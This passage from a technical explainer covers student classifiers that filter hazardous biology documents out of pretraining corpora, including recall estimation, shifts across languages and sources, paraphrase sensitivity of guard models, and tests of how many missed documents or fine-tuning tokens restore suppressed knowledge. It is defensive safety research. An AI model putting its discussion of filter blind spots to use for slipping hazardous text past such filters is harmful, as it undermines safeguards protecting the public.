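To estimate recall, the developer in the example also needs to know how many of the 9.8 million documents the student passed are hazardous. The judge labels 20,000 of them and marks 100, or 0.5 percent, as hazardous. Reusing the error rates from the flagged documents would give a Rogan–Gladen estimate of (0.005 − 0.15) / 0.75, or minus 19 percent. Software that rounds negative estimates up to zero would report that the student missed no hazardous documents.

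The error rates don't transfer because flagged documents are harder to judge. A judge that wrongly flags 15 percent of harmless virology papers may almost never wrongly flag a recipe. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists its assumption of constant error rates as a limitation of its estimate. Experts therefore have to read documents from each band.

When hazards are this rare, a purely random expert sample would contain very few of them. Experts can work more efficiently by reading all 100 documents the judge flagged and a random sample of those it did not. Suppose they confirm 40 of the 100 and find no hazards in 1,000 of the rest. The best estimate is then that 40 in 20,000 of the documents the student passed are hazardous, or 19,600 in total. About 41 percent of the 200,000 documents the student flagged are hazardous, or 82,000, so its estimated recall is 82,000 / 101,600,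 or 81 percent.

The uncertainty is large, because the rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000 even after finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 1,000. At that rate, the student and the judge would both have missed another 29,000 hazardous documents among the 9.75 million. Recall could then be as low as 63 percent, even if every other figure were exact. To rule out a recall below 75 percent, the experts would have to read about 3,800 of the documents that the judge passed and find none of them hazardous.

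A developer should work out numbers like these before hiring experts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for choosing the number of gold labels, and warns that people who treat a model's labels as gold will plan for too few. Splitting the passed documents into score bands can reduce the experts' work if most misses lie just below the threshold. They would still need to read documents from the lowest band, which contains the great majority of the text in most corpora.

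## Unfamiliar domains, languages and wording

An audit measures a student on one corpus at one time. If the developer later adds forum archives, Spanish pages or next year's web crawl, the student has to classify text unlike its training documents, and its error rates may change a lot. The teacher is less affected because it learned from an enormous range of text and applies a written rubric. The student has only the labelled examples, and using any feature that separates the two classes in those examples lowers its training loss.

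In the *Deep Ignorance* training set, hazardous documents make up 11 percent of web pages but 44 percent of everything else, which consists of papers, other curated documents and rewrites. The odds that a text is hazardous are therefore about six times higher if it is not a web page. A student that relies on this difference may give a web page a much lower score than a paper describing the same method.

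### New sources and formats

A student can rely too much on the vocabulary of the field it was trained on. If it was trained mostly on virology papers, it may pass a dangerous text about bacteria because the text lacks virology terms, and flag a harmless virology reading list because the list is full of them. Unfamiliar formats may also explain some of the false alarms in the Dolma 3 audit, such as those on domain ownership records.

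To measure the problem, the developer can score both student and teacher on gold-labelled documents from a source not used in training. Mendu and colleagues' results come close to such a test. Their student's F1 was 0.12 lower on OpenAI's short moderation texts than on web pages, while their GPT-4o prompt's was only 0.03 lower. The two drops aren't strictly comparable because the web-page scores used different reference labels.

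Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, ran a larger test on chatbot prompts. They distilled Llama Guard 3 8B into small student models that run on ordinary processors, using up to 97,000 prompts from 19 public datasets. They held out five other collections of harmful prompts for testing, with labels that didn't come from the teacher, and deleted any training prompt that exactly matched a test prompt. The students matched the teacher to within the margin of error on adversarial prompts from these collections, but the teacher did better on a cleaner reference set.

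This is encouraging, but matching the teacher was a modest standard, since Llama Guard's F1, averaged over categories, was only 0.517 on the test labels. The sources were new, but the format was still a short prompt to a chatbot. The five collections contain no harmless prompts, so the team measured false alarms on 600 harmless prompts held back from the training sources. The smallest generative student flagged 3.8 percent of them and the teacher 4.8 percent, a difference of about six prompts. Because the students had trained on other prompts from the same sources, they might raise more false alarms on harmless text from new sources.

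Text from language models is another unfamiliar format that changes with each new model. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on such text and found profanity in 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. The profanity led OpenAI's moderation classifier to flag some text that people had labelled harmless. A follow-up, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), found that detectors still did much worse on human-written text than on machine-written text. The human samples came from a separate dataset with its own labels, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who tests a filter only on generated documents, as Chen and colleagues did, could easily overestimate its performance on human-written pages.

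Generated text can also be too uniform to train on. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language. Models trained on generated toxic text scored up to 30 percent lower than models trained on human examples, which the team attributes to the generators' small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. A student classifier trained on generated hazardous documents might likewise learn a few recurring phrases and miss other wordings of the same content, although the models in this study rewrote text rather than classifying it.

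The developer can remedy an unfamiliar format by having the teacher label both hazardous and harmless documents in it. If hazardous documents make up the same share of every format in the training set, the format no longer helps to predict the label. The student's scores will then be too high for formats where hazards are rare in the corpus, but the developer can correct for that by setting a separate threshold for each format. A format missing from the training set is harder to correct for, because no threshold will help if the student ranks that format's hazardous documents below its harmless ones.

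### JQL and 35 languages

An encoder trained mainly on English may split a Finnish or Thai sentence into fragments that it represents poorly. A list of English keywords would also stop most pages in other languages from reaching the student. Multilingual encoders avoid the first problem by giving a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. A classification head trained on labels in one language can then score pages in another.

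Ali and colleagues tested how far this works with JQL ("Judging Quality across Languages"), a filter for educational value. To get gold labels, they chose 511 English web pages from FineWeb-Edu's labelled sample, 100 for each score from 0 to 4 and the only 11 with a 5. After a training session, 15 of their colleagues scored the pages, three people to a page. A majority agreed on 78.5 percent of the pages. DeepL and GPT-4o then translated the pages into 35 European languages, and each translation kept the human score of its original.

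Ali and colleagues used these translations to test twelve candidate judges. They gave every judge the same English prompt, whatever the language of the page, and measured Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical. Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B did best, and most models did about as well in small languages as in large ones. Each of the top three then scored more than 14 million web pages, up to 500,000 per language, three times. This took about 24,500 H100 GPU-hours.

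The student is a frozen multilingual encoder, Snowflake's Arctic Embed 2.0, topped by a head, a small neural network with about a million weights. Ali and colleagues trained a separate head for each of the three judges. The heads' correlation with the human scores averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 over the 35 languages, slightly better than the judges' own, partly because the heads give continuous scores instead of whole numbers. Two other encoders gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.74. Fine-tuning the whole encoder took far longer and gave a worse result.

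Ali and colleagues also trained heads on one group of languages and tested them on another. Heads trained on related languages did best, but those trained outside the language family were only slightly worse. The heads were clearly weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque, even when trained on those languages.

The hardest test used the 511 pages translated into Arabic, Thai and Chinese, three languages no head had been trained on. Correlations were about as high as in the European languages, and higher than the European average in Thai. The team then filtered web text in all three languages and trained 2-billion-parameter models on it. These did better than models trained on FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus filtered with hand-written rules. Compared with those rules, JQL kept 2 percent more text in Arabic and 40 percent less in Thai.

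The heads had not been trained on the three languages, but the encoder may have been. Ali and colleagues suggest that performance was poor on Irish, Maltese and Basque because Snowflake's training data contained little of them. If so, a developer should worry less about which languages have labels than about how much of each language the encoder was trained on. Low-resource languages also gained most from a longer context. Reading up to 8,192 tokens instead of 512 raised the correlation by about 7 points on average and by up to 12 in languages such as Irish and Maltese, probably because the encoder splits their words into more tokens, so 512 tokens cover less of the page.

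Ali and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that the gold-labelled pages in every language are translations of the same 511 English pages. The test can show that a Thai translation gets a similar score to its original, but not that the student can judge a page that a Thai author wrote for Thai readers, with local slang, institutions and formats.

### Two studies from 2026

A group at EPFL in Lausanne took this approach further in two papers. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) reused two existing English filters instead of collecting new judgments from a large model. They had Qwen3-32B translate about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, which took 750 H100 GPU-hours, and scored the translations with FineWeb-Edu's student and DataComp-LM's fastText classifier.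 They then trained a new student to predict these scores from a frozen embedding of the original page. FineWeb-Edu's student had itself learned from Llama 3, so a new student trained on its scores is two distillation steps removed from Llama 3.

The team used each student to select the best 10 percent of pages in 21 languages and trained 1-billion-parameter models on those pages. Across the four combinations of two English filters and two encoders, the models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 40.9 to 41.5 percent. The number of languages in the student's training data made just as little difference.

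| Languages the student trained on | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No student, rule-based filtering only | 38.5% |
| English | 40.8% |
| English and 5 others | 41.2% |
| English and 10 others | 40.8% |
| English and 20 others | 41.4% |
| English and 40 others | 41.2% |
| English and 100 others | 41.4% |

A filter trained only on English achieved nearly 80 percent of the largest gain. However, on a test of cultural knowledge, 8-billion-parameter models scored 59.3 percent with the English-only filter and 61.6 percent with the filter trained on all the languages.

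In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained students on chosen examples instead of scores. The good examples came from sources such as encyclopedia articles and instruction datasets, and the bad ones were random web pages. The team used students trained on different language families to select French pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection.

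| Student trained on | Rank correlation with the French student | Average benchmark score in French |
|---|---|---|
| No student | | 39.5% |
| French | 1 | 40.9% |
| Five other Romance languages | 0.71 | 40.6% |
| Four Nordic languages | 0.88 | 41.5% |

A student that had never trained on French thus chose French pages at least as well as one trained only on French. The Nordic student's lead is probably noise, because changing the random seed used to sample its training examples could move the French average by 0.8 points. Turki and colleagues suggest that the Romance student did worse because it had learned grammatical patterns that don't quite fit French. But it also trained on a broader set of good examples than the other two students in the correlation test, which could explain its low correlation equally well.

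They also caution that the students may have transferred an ability to detect format rather than quality, because encyclopedia articles and instruction datasets have a recognisable layout in every language.

### From good pages to dangerous ones

These results are good evidence that a frozen multilingual encoder preserves subject and genre across languages, so a developer can expect a student trained on English hazard labels to recognise virology in French or Chinese. None of the three studies tested whether such a student can tell dangerous virology from ordinary virology in those languages, or any similar distinction. Sabolčec and colleagues leave toxicity filters to future work. If the transfer depends on format, a hazard filter may gain little from it, because dangerous and harmless papers have the same format.

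A fixed score threshold can also fail in a new language, since scores often shift between languages. The results don't show this problem because all three studies kept a fixed share of the pages in each language, so only the order of the scores mattered. Sabolčec and colleagues found that their student still scored encyclopedia-style articles above ordinary web pages in languages it hadn't trained on, but gave both lower scores. The Nordic student in Turki and colleagues' experiment scored 90 percent of French web pages below 0.027, so a threshold of 0.5 would have kept far fewer than the 10 percent they wanted.

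A quality filter can work around this by always keeping the top-scoring tenth of documents, but a hazard filter can't keep or remove a fixed share, because the share of hazardous pages may differ between languages and the developer doesn't know it. If the filter instead uses a single threshold, it misses more hazardous documents when scores fall. Suppose a change of language divides the odds implied by a student's scores by four. A document that would score 0.03 in English then scores 0.0077, below the 0.0105 threshold that O'Brien and colleagues used, so the filter keeps it.

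The developer can estimate the shift, and set a first threshold for each major language, by translating known hazardous and harmless documents into that language and comparing their scores with those of the originals. Since translations can differ from pages originally written in the language, the teacher should also label pages from every large language in the corpus, including pages just below the threshold. For small languages that the encoder handles poorly, it may be better to translate the pages into English and run the English student on them. At the rate Sabolčec and colleagues report, one H100 translates about 6,700 pages an hour, so translation is realistic for a few million pages but not for a few billion.

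### The same meaning in other words

Two texts in the same language can mean the same thing and still get different scores. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured this in *Guarding the Meaning* using six open guard models, which are language models that check whether a chatbot's answer is safe. One model gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to another polite refusal that contained the word "unsafe".

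For the main test, a small language model paraphrased a set of answers and discarded any paraphrases that changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos then counted how many answers had at least one paraphrase that crossed the 0.5 threshold.

| Safety score of the original answer | Answers with a changed label, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or more (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
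| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
| 0.25 or less (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

Several of the percentages behind the last row correspond to simple fractions, such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that some models rated only a handful of answers confidently unsafe. The row may therefore be weak evidence against relying on such a model to catch harmful text.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in guard models for AI agents. Rewording English instructions changed at most 1.4 percent more verdicts than a placebo condition did, and it almost never reduced recall. The two studies use different guards and texts, and they also count changes differently. If each paraphrase has an independent 1.4 percent chance of changing the label, about 19 percent of texts with 15 paraphrases will have at least one change. The counting method therefore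 explains some of the disagreement, but not rates of 50 percent or more.

Neither study tested a small distilled encoder or long documents, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from a corpus filter. Rewording one sentence should matter less in a long document, which contains many cues, than in a one-line answer. However, a low threshold makes small changes in score matter more. At a threshold of 0.0105, a change from 0.02 to 0.005 decides whether the document stays. A paraphrase test should therefore use the filter's real threshold, not 0.5.

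Pinneri and Louizos also propose a remedy that needs no new labels. For each set of *n* paraphrases with scores *p*₁ to *pₙ*, they choose one target score *t* and train the model to reduce

(1 / *n*) × Σ |*pᵢ* − *t*|

When the target was the mean of the paraphrases' scores, labels changed less often, but the scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell. A target that depends on the distribution of the scores gave better results. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so that the outliers don't pull it up. If a few score as much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and otherwise it is about the 40th. The share of answers with a changed label fell from 36 to 15 percent, averaged over the six models and the three rows of the table. Accuracy on a separate human-labelled benchmark rose for five of the six models.

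The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the models hadn't trained on, such as legal jargon and Shakespearean English. After the training, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian changed their labels less often for confidently unsafe answers but more often for confidently safe ones. The rate for safe answers rose from 6 to 10 percent in one model and from 19 to 27 percent in the other. In a corpus filter, this would mean more false alarms on harmless text in an unusual style.

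The method also assumes that each paraphrase keeps the original's meaning. The earlier cheese example depends on whether the vinegar goes in before or after the milk boils. If a paraphrase drops that detail and training still pushes both versions towards the same score, the student learns to ignore a detail the rubric depends on. For a hazard filter, someone who knows the field should check a sample of the paraphrases.

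### Holding out whole sources

Developers usually set aside a random sample of about a tenth of their labelled documents for testing. Pages from one website share a template, an author or a topic, so splitting them at random has the same flaw as separating a paper from its rewrites. Suppose a student catches 95 percent of hazardous documents from sources in its training set and 60 percent from other sources. Recall measured on a random split would be 95 percent, because every source in the test set is also in the training set. If half of the hazardous documents in the corpus come from other sources, true recall is 77.5 percent.

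A better test removes a whole group from training and uses it only for testing.

| Held out | Example | A large drop suggests that the student relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Source | All pages from a set of websites or journals | Templates, authors, recurring phrases |
| Format | Train on papers and exams, test on forum posts | Layout and tone |
| Field | Train on viruses, test on bacteria | One field's vocabulary |
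| Language | Train on English, test on native Spanish pages | Features of English |
| Wording | Test on checked paraphrases of the test documents | Particular phrases |

Each held-out group needs both hazardous and harmless documents. If a source contains only one class, the test can measure recall or false alarms but not both, a problem Cruz Filho and colleagues had with their harmful benchmarks. The documents also need to be checked for near-duplicates, because websites copy one another and exact matching misses a copy with a new headline.

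The new documents may simply be harder, so the teacher should take the same test, with gold labels for both:

transfer loss = (student's fall in recall) − (teacher's fall in recall)

If the student's recall falls from 92 to 70 percent while the teacher's falls from 90 to 84, the student has lost 16 points more than the teacher. More labels from this teacher could probably recover much of that transfer loss. If both fall by 22 points, the student has reproduced the teacher's judgments faithfully, and the developer needs a better teacher or a clearer rubric.

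Results for held-out sources are less precise than the number of documents would imply. If recall varies between sources with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test on ten sources has a margin of error of about 14 points, however many documents each source contributes. Labeling 50 documents from each of 40 websites is therefore better than labeling 500 from each of four. The developer can also rotate the groups so that each serves once as the test set. This requires retraining the student for each rotation, but O'Brien and colleagues' student took only 0.02 percent of the language model's training compute, so ten rotations would take about 0.2 percent. The final student should train on all the groups.

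### When the web or the rubric changes

A student that passes all these tests can still become outdated as new terms come into use, new models change how machine-written pages read, and experts revise their view of what is dangerous. Few measurements show how quickly this happens, since the experiments above compare collections rather than years, so developers have to watch for drift in their own corpora.

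An old test set can't show whether the student performs worse on newer crawls, because an unchanged student gives unchanged documents the same scores every time. The developer needs a sample from each new crawl. The developer can track the share of documents that the student flags without new labels, but that share can rise either because hazardous documents have become more common or because the student has started to misjudge a new kind of page. The developer needs new labels to distinguish these explanations. Detecting a fall in recall from 90 to 80 percent with reasonable reliability takes about 200 hazardous documents from each crawl, so smaller declines will usually go unnoticed.

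What to do next depends on what has changed:

- If only the prevalence has changed, the old labels and the student are still good, and the developer can adjust the threshold. When prevalence doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the true odds of hazard at any given score double too. Keeping the same balance between the two kinds of error then means lowering a threshold of 0.0105 to about 0.005.
- If the text has changed, the old labels are still right but no longer cover the corpus. The teacher should label documents from the new crawl, especially in formats where the student and teacher disagree, and the student should train on old and new labels together.
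- If the rubric has changed, some of the old labels are wrong, and the new student has to score the old crawls as well as the new one.

Narrowing a rubric takes less work than widening it, because only documents already labeled hazardous can change class. In a training set like that of *Deep Ignorance*, the teacher would have to relabel 67,517 documents, which would cost about $450 at the price Li, Zeller and colleagues paid for their grade-level labels. If the rubric is widened, any of the 130,667 harmless documents might count as hazardous. Checking them would still cost less than $900, but few may concern the new hazard, because the developer wasn't looking for it when collecting the documents. The developer would have to search the corpus again, with new keywords and new examples from experts.

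## What classifier errors do to the model trained on the filtered corpus

The developer wants to control what the language model learns, but recall and precision count every document equally, and some documents matter much more than others. A student that misses one of 200 papers reporting the same hazardous finding has probably done little harm, but if only one web page gives a complete protocol, whether the model can learn that protocol depends on whether the student catches that page.

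Suppose *k* documents contain the same fact, and the student catches each one independently with probability *r*. On average *k*(1 − *r*) copies survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *r*ᵏ. With a recall of 95 percent:

| Documents containing the fact | Average copies left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50 | Nearly 100% |

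The filter erases most rare facts completely and leaves a few copies of nearly every common one. Whether those copies are enough to teach the fact depends on the model. The student classifier's errors are rarely independent. If every copy of a method appears in a kind of forum post that the student misses, all the copies survive, though another student with the same overall recall might have removed them all.

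False positives vary in importance too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) trained two students, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a large model's labels of useful factual documents. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents quite differently. Adding documents that the larger student scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent benchmark gains, so the smaller student had been rejecting valuable text, which its classification score did not reveal.

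### Four filters in *Deep Ignorance*

The most direct way to judge a filter is to train a model on the documents it keeps. O'Brien and colleagues tested four combinations of their keyword list and their student by choosing, in each of two training stages, whether to remove every document that matched the list or let the student clear some of the matches. Below, proxy knowledge is the average score on two versions of the WMDP biology test, where guessing gives 25 percent, and general knowledge is the average score on four benchmarks.

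| First stage (500 billion tokens) | Final stage (50 billion tokens) | Proxy knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| All matches removed | All matches removed | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| All matches removed | Student clears some | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Student clears some | Student clears some | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Student clears some | All matches removed | 30.97% | 56.22% |

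The keyword list alone removed two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. Using the student in both stages raised the score by 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from random error. The two versions of the test have 868 and 1,076 questions, so the random error in each average is about a point. The team also trained only one model for each combination. On this evidence, the four filters suppress proxy knowledge about equally well.

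The student could only clear documents that the list had flagged, so it returned text to the corpus, with little or no increase in proxy knowledge. In the final stage, the list matched 9.36 percent of documents and the student cleared nearly half of these, or about 3.9 million. For one model, O'Brien and colleagues used the list alone in the first stage and the student in the final one, and replaced the removed documents with others that the list had matched and the student had cleared. That model was therefore trained on extra text close to the hazardous topics, but it still scored only 30.38 percent.

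It is less clear that the returned text improved the models. The general-knowledge average was 1.8 points higher with the student in both stages than with the list alone, but more than half of that gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores seem unstable. O'Brien and colleagues report 47.08 percent for the unfiltered model in one table and 51.87 percent in another. With the higher figure, the unfiltered model's average would be 57.25 percent, almost the same as the average with the student in both stages.

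MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, is more likely to reveal lost science. The unfiltered model scored 44.92 percent. Models whose final stage excluded every match scored 43.2 percent, and those that used the student to filter the final stage scored 43.9 and 44.8 percent. The student may matter most in that stage because academic papers make up nearly a quarter of its tokens. But because MMLU covers so many subjects, a filter could seriously damage a model's knowledge of virology or immunology without changing the total score much. Developers who want to measure the harm from false positives should report scores on ordinary biology separately for every filter.

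### A released model that could settle more

All four filters were strict. O'Brien and colleagues also trained and released a model using a looser filter, raising the student's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5. That filter removed 0.94 percent of first-stage documents, compared with 8.42 percent for the list alone.

They report no results for this model, which is missing from both their comparison of filters and the list of models tested in their main experiments. Nobody else seems to have published an evaluation of it either. This is unfortunate because its filter removed about as many first-stage documents as the Llama judge would probably have labelled hazardous. If the model scored near 30 percent on proxy knowledge, removing roughly the hazardous documents would be enough, and almost nine in ten of the list's removals would have been unnecessary for this test. If it scored near 40 percent,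 much of the knowledge would have come from documents the student considered probably harmless. Anyone can download the model and run the test with very little computing.

### What the test questions can detect

Some of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of them right. They also gave three language models the answer choices without the questions, and the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three models got the same 405 questions right, so the team set these aside as "shortcut" questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set.

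| Filter | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| All matches removed in both stages | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Student clears some in the final stage | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The filter that used the student looks slightly worse than the one that didn't on the full test but slightly better on the robust questions, so its apparent disadvantage comes entirely from the shortcut questions. The ordinary biology the student let through may have helped the model recognise which answers sounded right. A developer using the full test could mistake this for leaked hazardous knowledge and tighten a filter that was already working.

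The other version of the test presents each answer separately and takes the one the model finds most probable, after a correction for length, as its choice. The unfiltered model scored 36.34 percent, while the filtered models scored between 24.4 and 26.8 percent, about what guessing gives. The team also checked whether the filtered model scored lower simply because it was unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the robust scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, leaving the gap unchanged.

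A score at chance is a good result, but if a filter with 95 percent recall already brings the model down to chance, which is 25 percent, the test can't show whether 99 percent recall would have been better. The models were also weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78 to 86 percent for four open models on the same questions. A model that strong may learn from the scattered documents a filter misses, even if the smaller model learned nothing from them.

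The filter was built largely from WMDP's own papers, so the test covers the topics the filter was best prepared to find. A hazardous method from a field that WMDP leaves out could pass through the filter without affecting the score.

### When the student also chooses what to train against

Filtering only withholds text, but in DETER, Glarou and Jaggi also use some of the removed documents to push the model away from the unwanted subject during pretraining. If the student wrongly flags a harmless document, the model loses that document and can also be pushed away from its content. They use medicine as a proxy for a hazardous subject, and their largest model has 1.03 billion parameters.

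The judge, Qwen3-30B, labelled 50,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu by majority vote over five answers. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on 300 pages the researchers had labelled by hand. The student is a logistic regression on frozen embeddings and reached an F1 of 0.78 against the judge's labels. Glarou and Jaggi rank the corpus by the student's score and use two cut-offs.

| Use of the documents | Share of corpus tokens | Recall | Precision |
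|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from ordinary training | Top 20% | 99% | 45% |
| Trained against | Top 5% | 51% | 94% |

After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one gradient ascent step on the top 5 percent of documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. This adds about 2 percent to the training compute.

For every 1,000 medical documents in the corpus, the student misses about 10. These stay in the ordinary training data and are missing from the set the model trains against. The student removes the other 990, along with about 1,210 non-medical documents. Most of the non-medical documents are only dropped from training, but about 33 score above the stricter second cut-off, so the model also trains against them. If Glarou and Jaggi had used one threshold for both purposes, more than half of the documents the model trained against would have been non-medical.

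The table gives how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to undo each method. The last two columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered model at predicting correct answers to biology questions.

| Parameters | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Tokens to undo DETER | Ratio | Biology loss, filtering alone | Biology loss, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
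| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

The ratio rises steeply with model size, while the extra damage to biology shrinks. The damage may shrink partly because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression in the largest model. Even for that model, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the pretraining tokens, so an attacker with medical text could still undo DETER with little training.

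The filtering-only column gives evidence about false positives. At the largest size, filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on other subjects. Almost all of the unintended damage was to biology, so an average over general benchmarks would barely show it. Filtering with a perfect student would still cause some of this damage, because medical documents also teach biology.

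Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the student, so the effect of its errors on DETER is unknown. Missed documents might matter less than under filtering alone. Training against half of the medical documents also made the model worse at medical papers and exam questions outside that set, and the same effect could counteract what it learns from the ten missed documents. False positives probably matter more. The student also selects some of the test documents, so a kind of medical text that it doesn't recognise could be missing from both the suppression training set and the test. Testing on medical papers and exams from other sources reduces this risk.

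### Measuring how many misses a model tolerates

None of these experiments shows how high a classifier's recall needs to be. O'Brien and colleagues and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* varied the student's threshold, but this changes recall and the number of false positives together, and the true recall on the corpus is unknown. A developer could measure the effect of misses directly by planting a known set of documents in the training data.

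1. Invent several hundred facts that appear nowhere else, such as the ripening times of imaginary cheeses, and write each into documents of several formats.
2. Divide the facts into groups and leave a different number of copies of each group in the corpus, from none to several hundred.
3. Train a model and ask it about every fact. The group with no copies shows what guessing achieves.
4. Repeat with larger models, and also test how quickly fine-tuning restores the facts.

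A single training run can show how learning a fact depends on the number of copies that survive filtering, because each fact can have a different number of surviving copies. If a real hazard appears in *k* documents and the model can see *c* of them without learning it, the required recall is 1 − *c* / *k*. With 100 documents and two tolerable copies, the classifier needs 98 percent recall. The developer should then repeat the experiment using a real student classifier to filter the copies, since the ones it misses may be concentrated among the clearest or most detailed versions.

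One disadvantage of invented facts is that a model can't infer them from the rest of the corpus, as it often can with real scientific facts. The experiment therefore also needs a real subject, with documents about it removed at known rates.

It appears that nobody has measured how a hazard filter's errors affect the model trained on the filtered corpus. The closest work is *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), which controlled exactly how much training signal remained for particular skills. In the main experiment, models learned chess from game records, and the skill was getting the king out of check. Marosi and Antal kept a fraction *f* of the moves made in check as training targets. The models still read the rest of those moves but weren't trained to predict them. Keeping 10 percent of the targets corresponds to a filter with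 90 percent recall.

They found that the odds of a legal reply, *p* / (1 − *p*), fell by a predictable factor:

odds with filtering / odds without filtering = (*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

*τ* is how much the rest of the corpus contributes to the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. Both models must be equally good at predicting everything else. As the models improved, *τ* fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015. The table applies the formula to a position where an unfiltered model would give legal replies a 95 percent probability.

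| Recall | Early in training (*τ* = 0.15) | Late in training (*τ* = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 68% |
| 95% | 77% | 55% |
| 99% | 73% | 32% |
| 100% | 71% | 22% |

Raising recall from 90 to 100 percent makes little difference early on, because the model learns so much of the skill from other moves, but it makes a large difference later. If hazardous knowledge behaves similarly, a test on a weak model will underestimate the value of high recall. The formula also suggests a rough stopping point, since raising recall further helps little once the miss rate is well below *τ*.

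The formula has been tested on few skills. Without adjustment, it worked for getting out of check in chess and for naming countries' capitals in a model with 7 billion parameters, but it was much less accurate for six other skills. Marosi and Antal mostly removed individual targets at random, whereas a student classifier removes whole documents and makes systematic errors. They did test removing whole documents in chess, where removing games that contained a check caused 78 to 87 percent of the delay caused by removing the same share of individual targets. A model also practises getting out of check in millions of positions, while a hazardous protocol may appear only a handful of times.

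Even perfect recall wouldn't make the effect of filtering permanent. When the withheld moves were put back in the training data, the chess models learned the skill with less than 1 percent of the data needed from scratch, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting the steps needed to restart training. More capable models needed less data.

### Whether a crude student is enough

The argument for using crude student classifiers is that very different filters have produced similar models. A keyword list alone, with a precision of around one half on its test sets, suppressed proxy knowledge as effectively as a list combined with a fine-tuned encoder. DETER's student is a linear formula applied to general-purpose embeddings. Filtering with Anthropic's small classifier reduced the model's margin above random guessing on the filtered subject by a third, with no significant loss elsewhere. A low threshold can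 also make up for poor labels if the developer has enough text to discard more of it. If a model needs many exposures to learn a fact, a few missed documents shouldn't matter.

In nearly all of these cases, though, the filter had low precision. The keyword list and DETER's removal cut-off both caught at least 98 percent of the target documents in their own tests. Glarou and Jaggi calculate that the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15 percent of medical documents in the corpus. The experiments therefore support accepting many false positives, but they provide much less evidence on whether misses are acceptable.

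The opposing view is that the tests would not detect the misses that matter. When a model learns the answer to one more of 868 questions, its average score rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. If that answer came from the only complete description of a dangerous method, the filter would still have failed at its main purpose. Glarou and Jaggi also cite *Beyond Data Filtering* for the finding that a model quickly improves at the unwanted subject when even a few documents pass the filter. The chess results suggest the same for stronger models.

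Both views could be right about different hazards. Background knowledge of virology is spread over thousands of documents, so a crude student can filter out much of it. Filtering out a short protocol on a single page requires a student that recognises that page, and a benchmark average can't show whether it does. For hazards like the protocol, the developer would have to ask experts which few documents would be worst to miss, check the student's score on each, and reject the student if it fails on any of them, whatever its overall recall.
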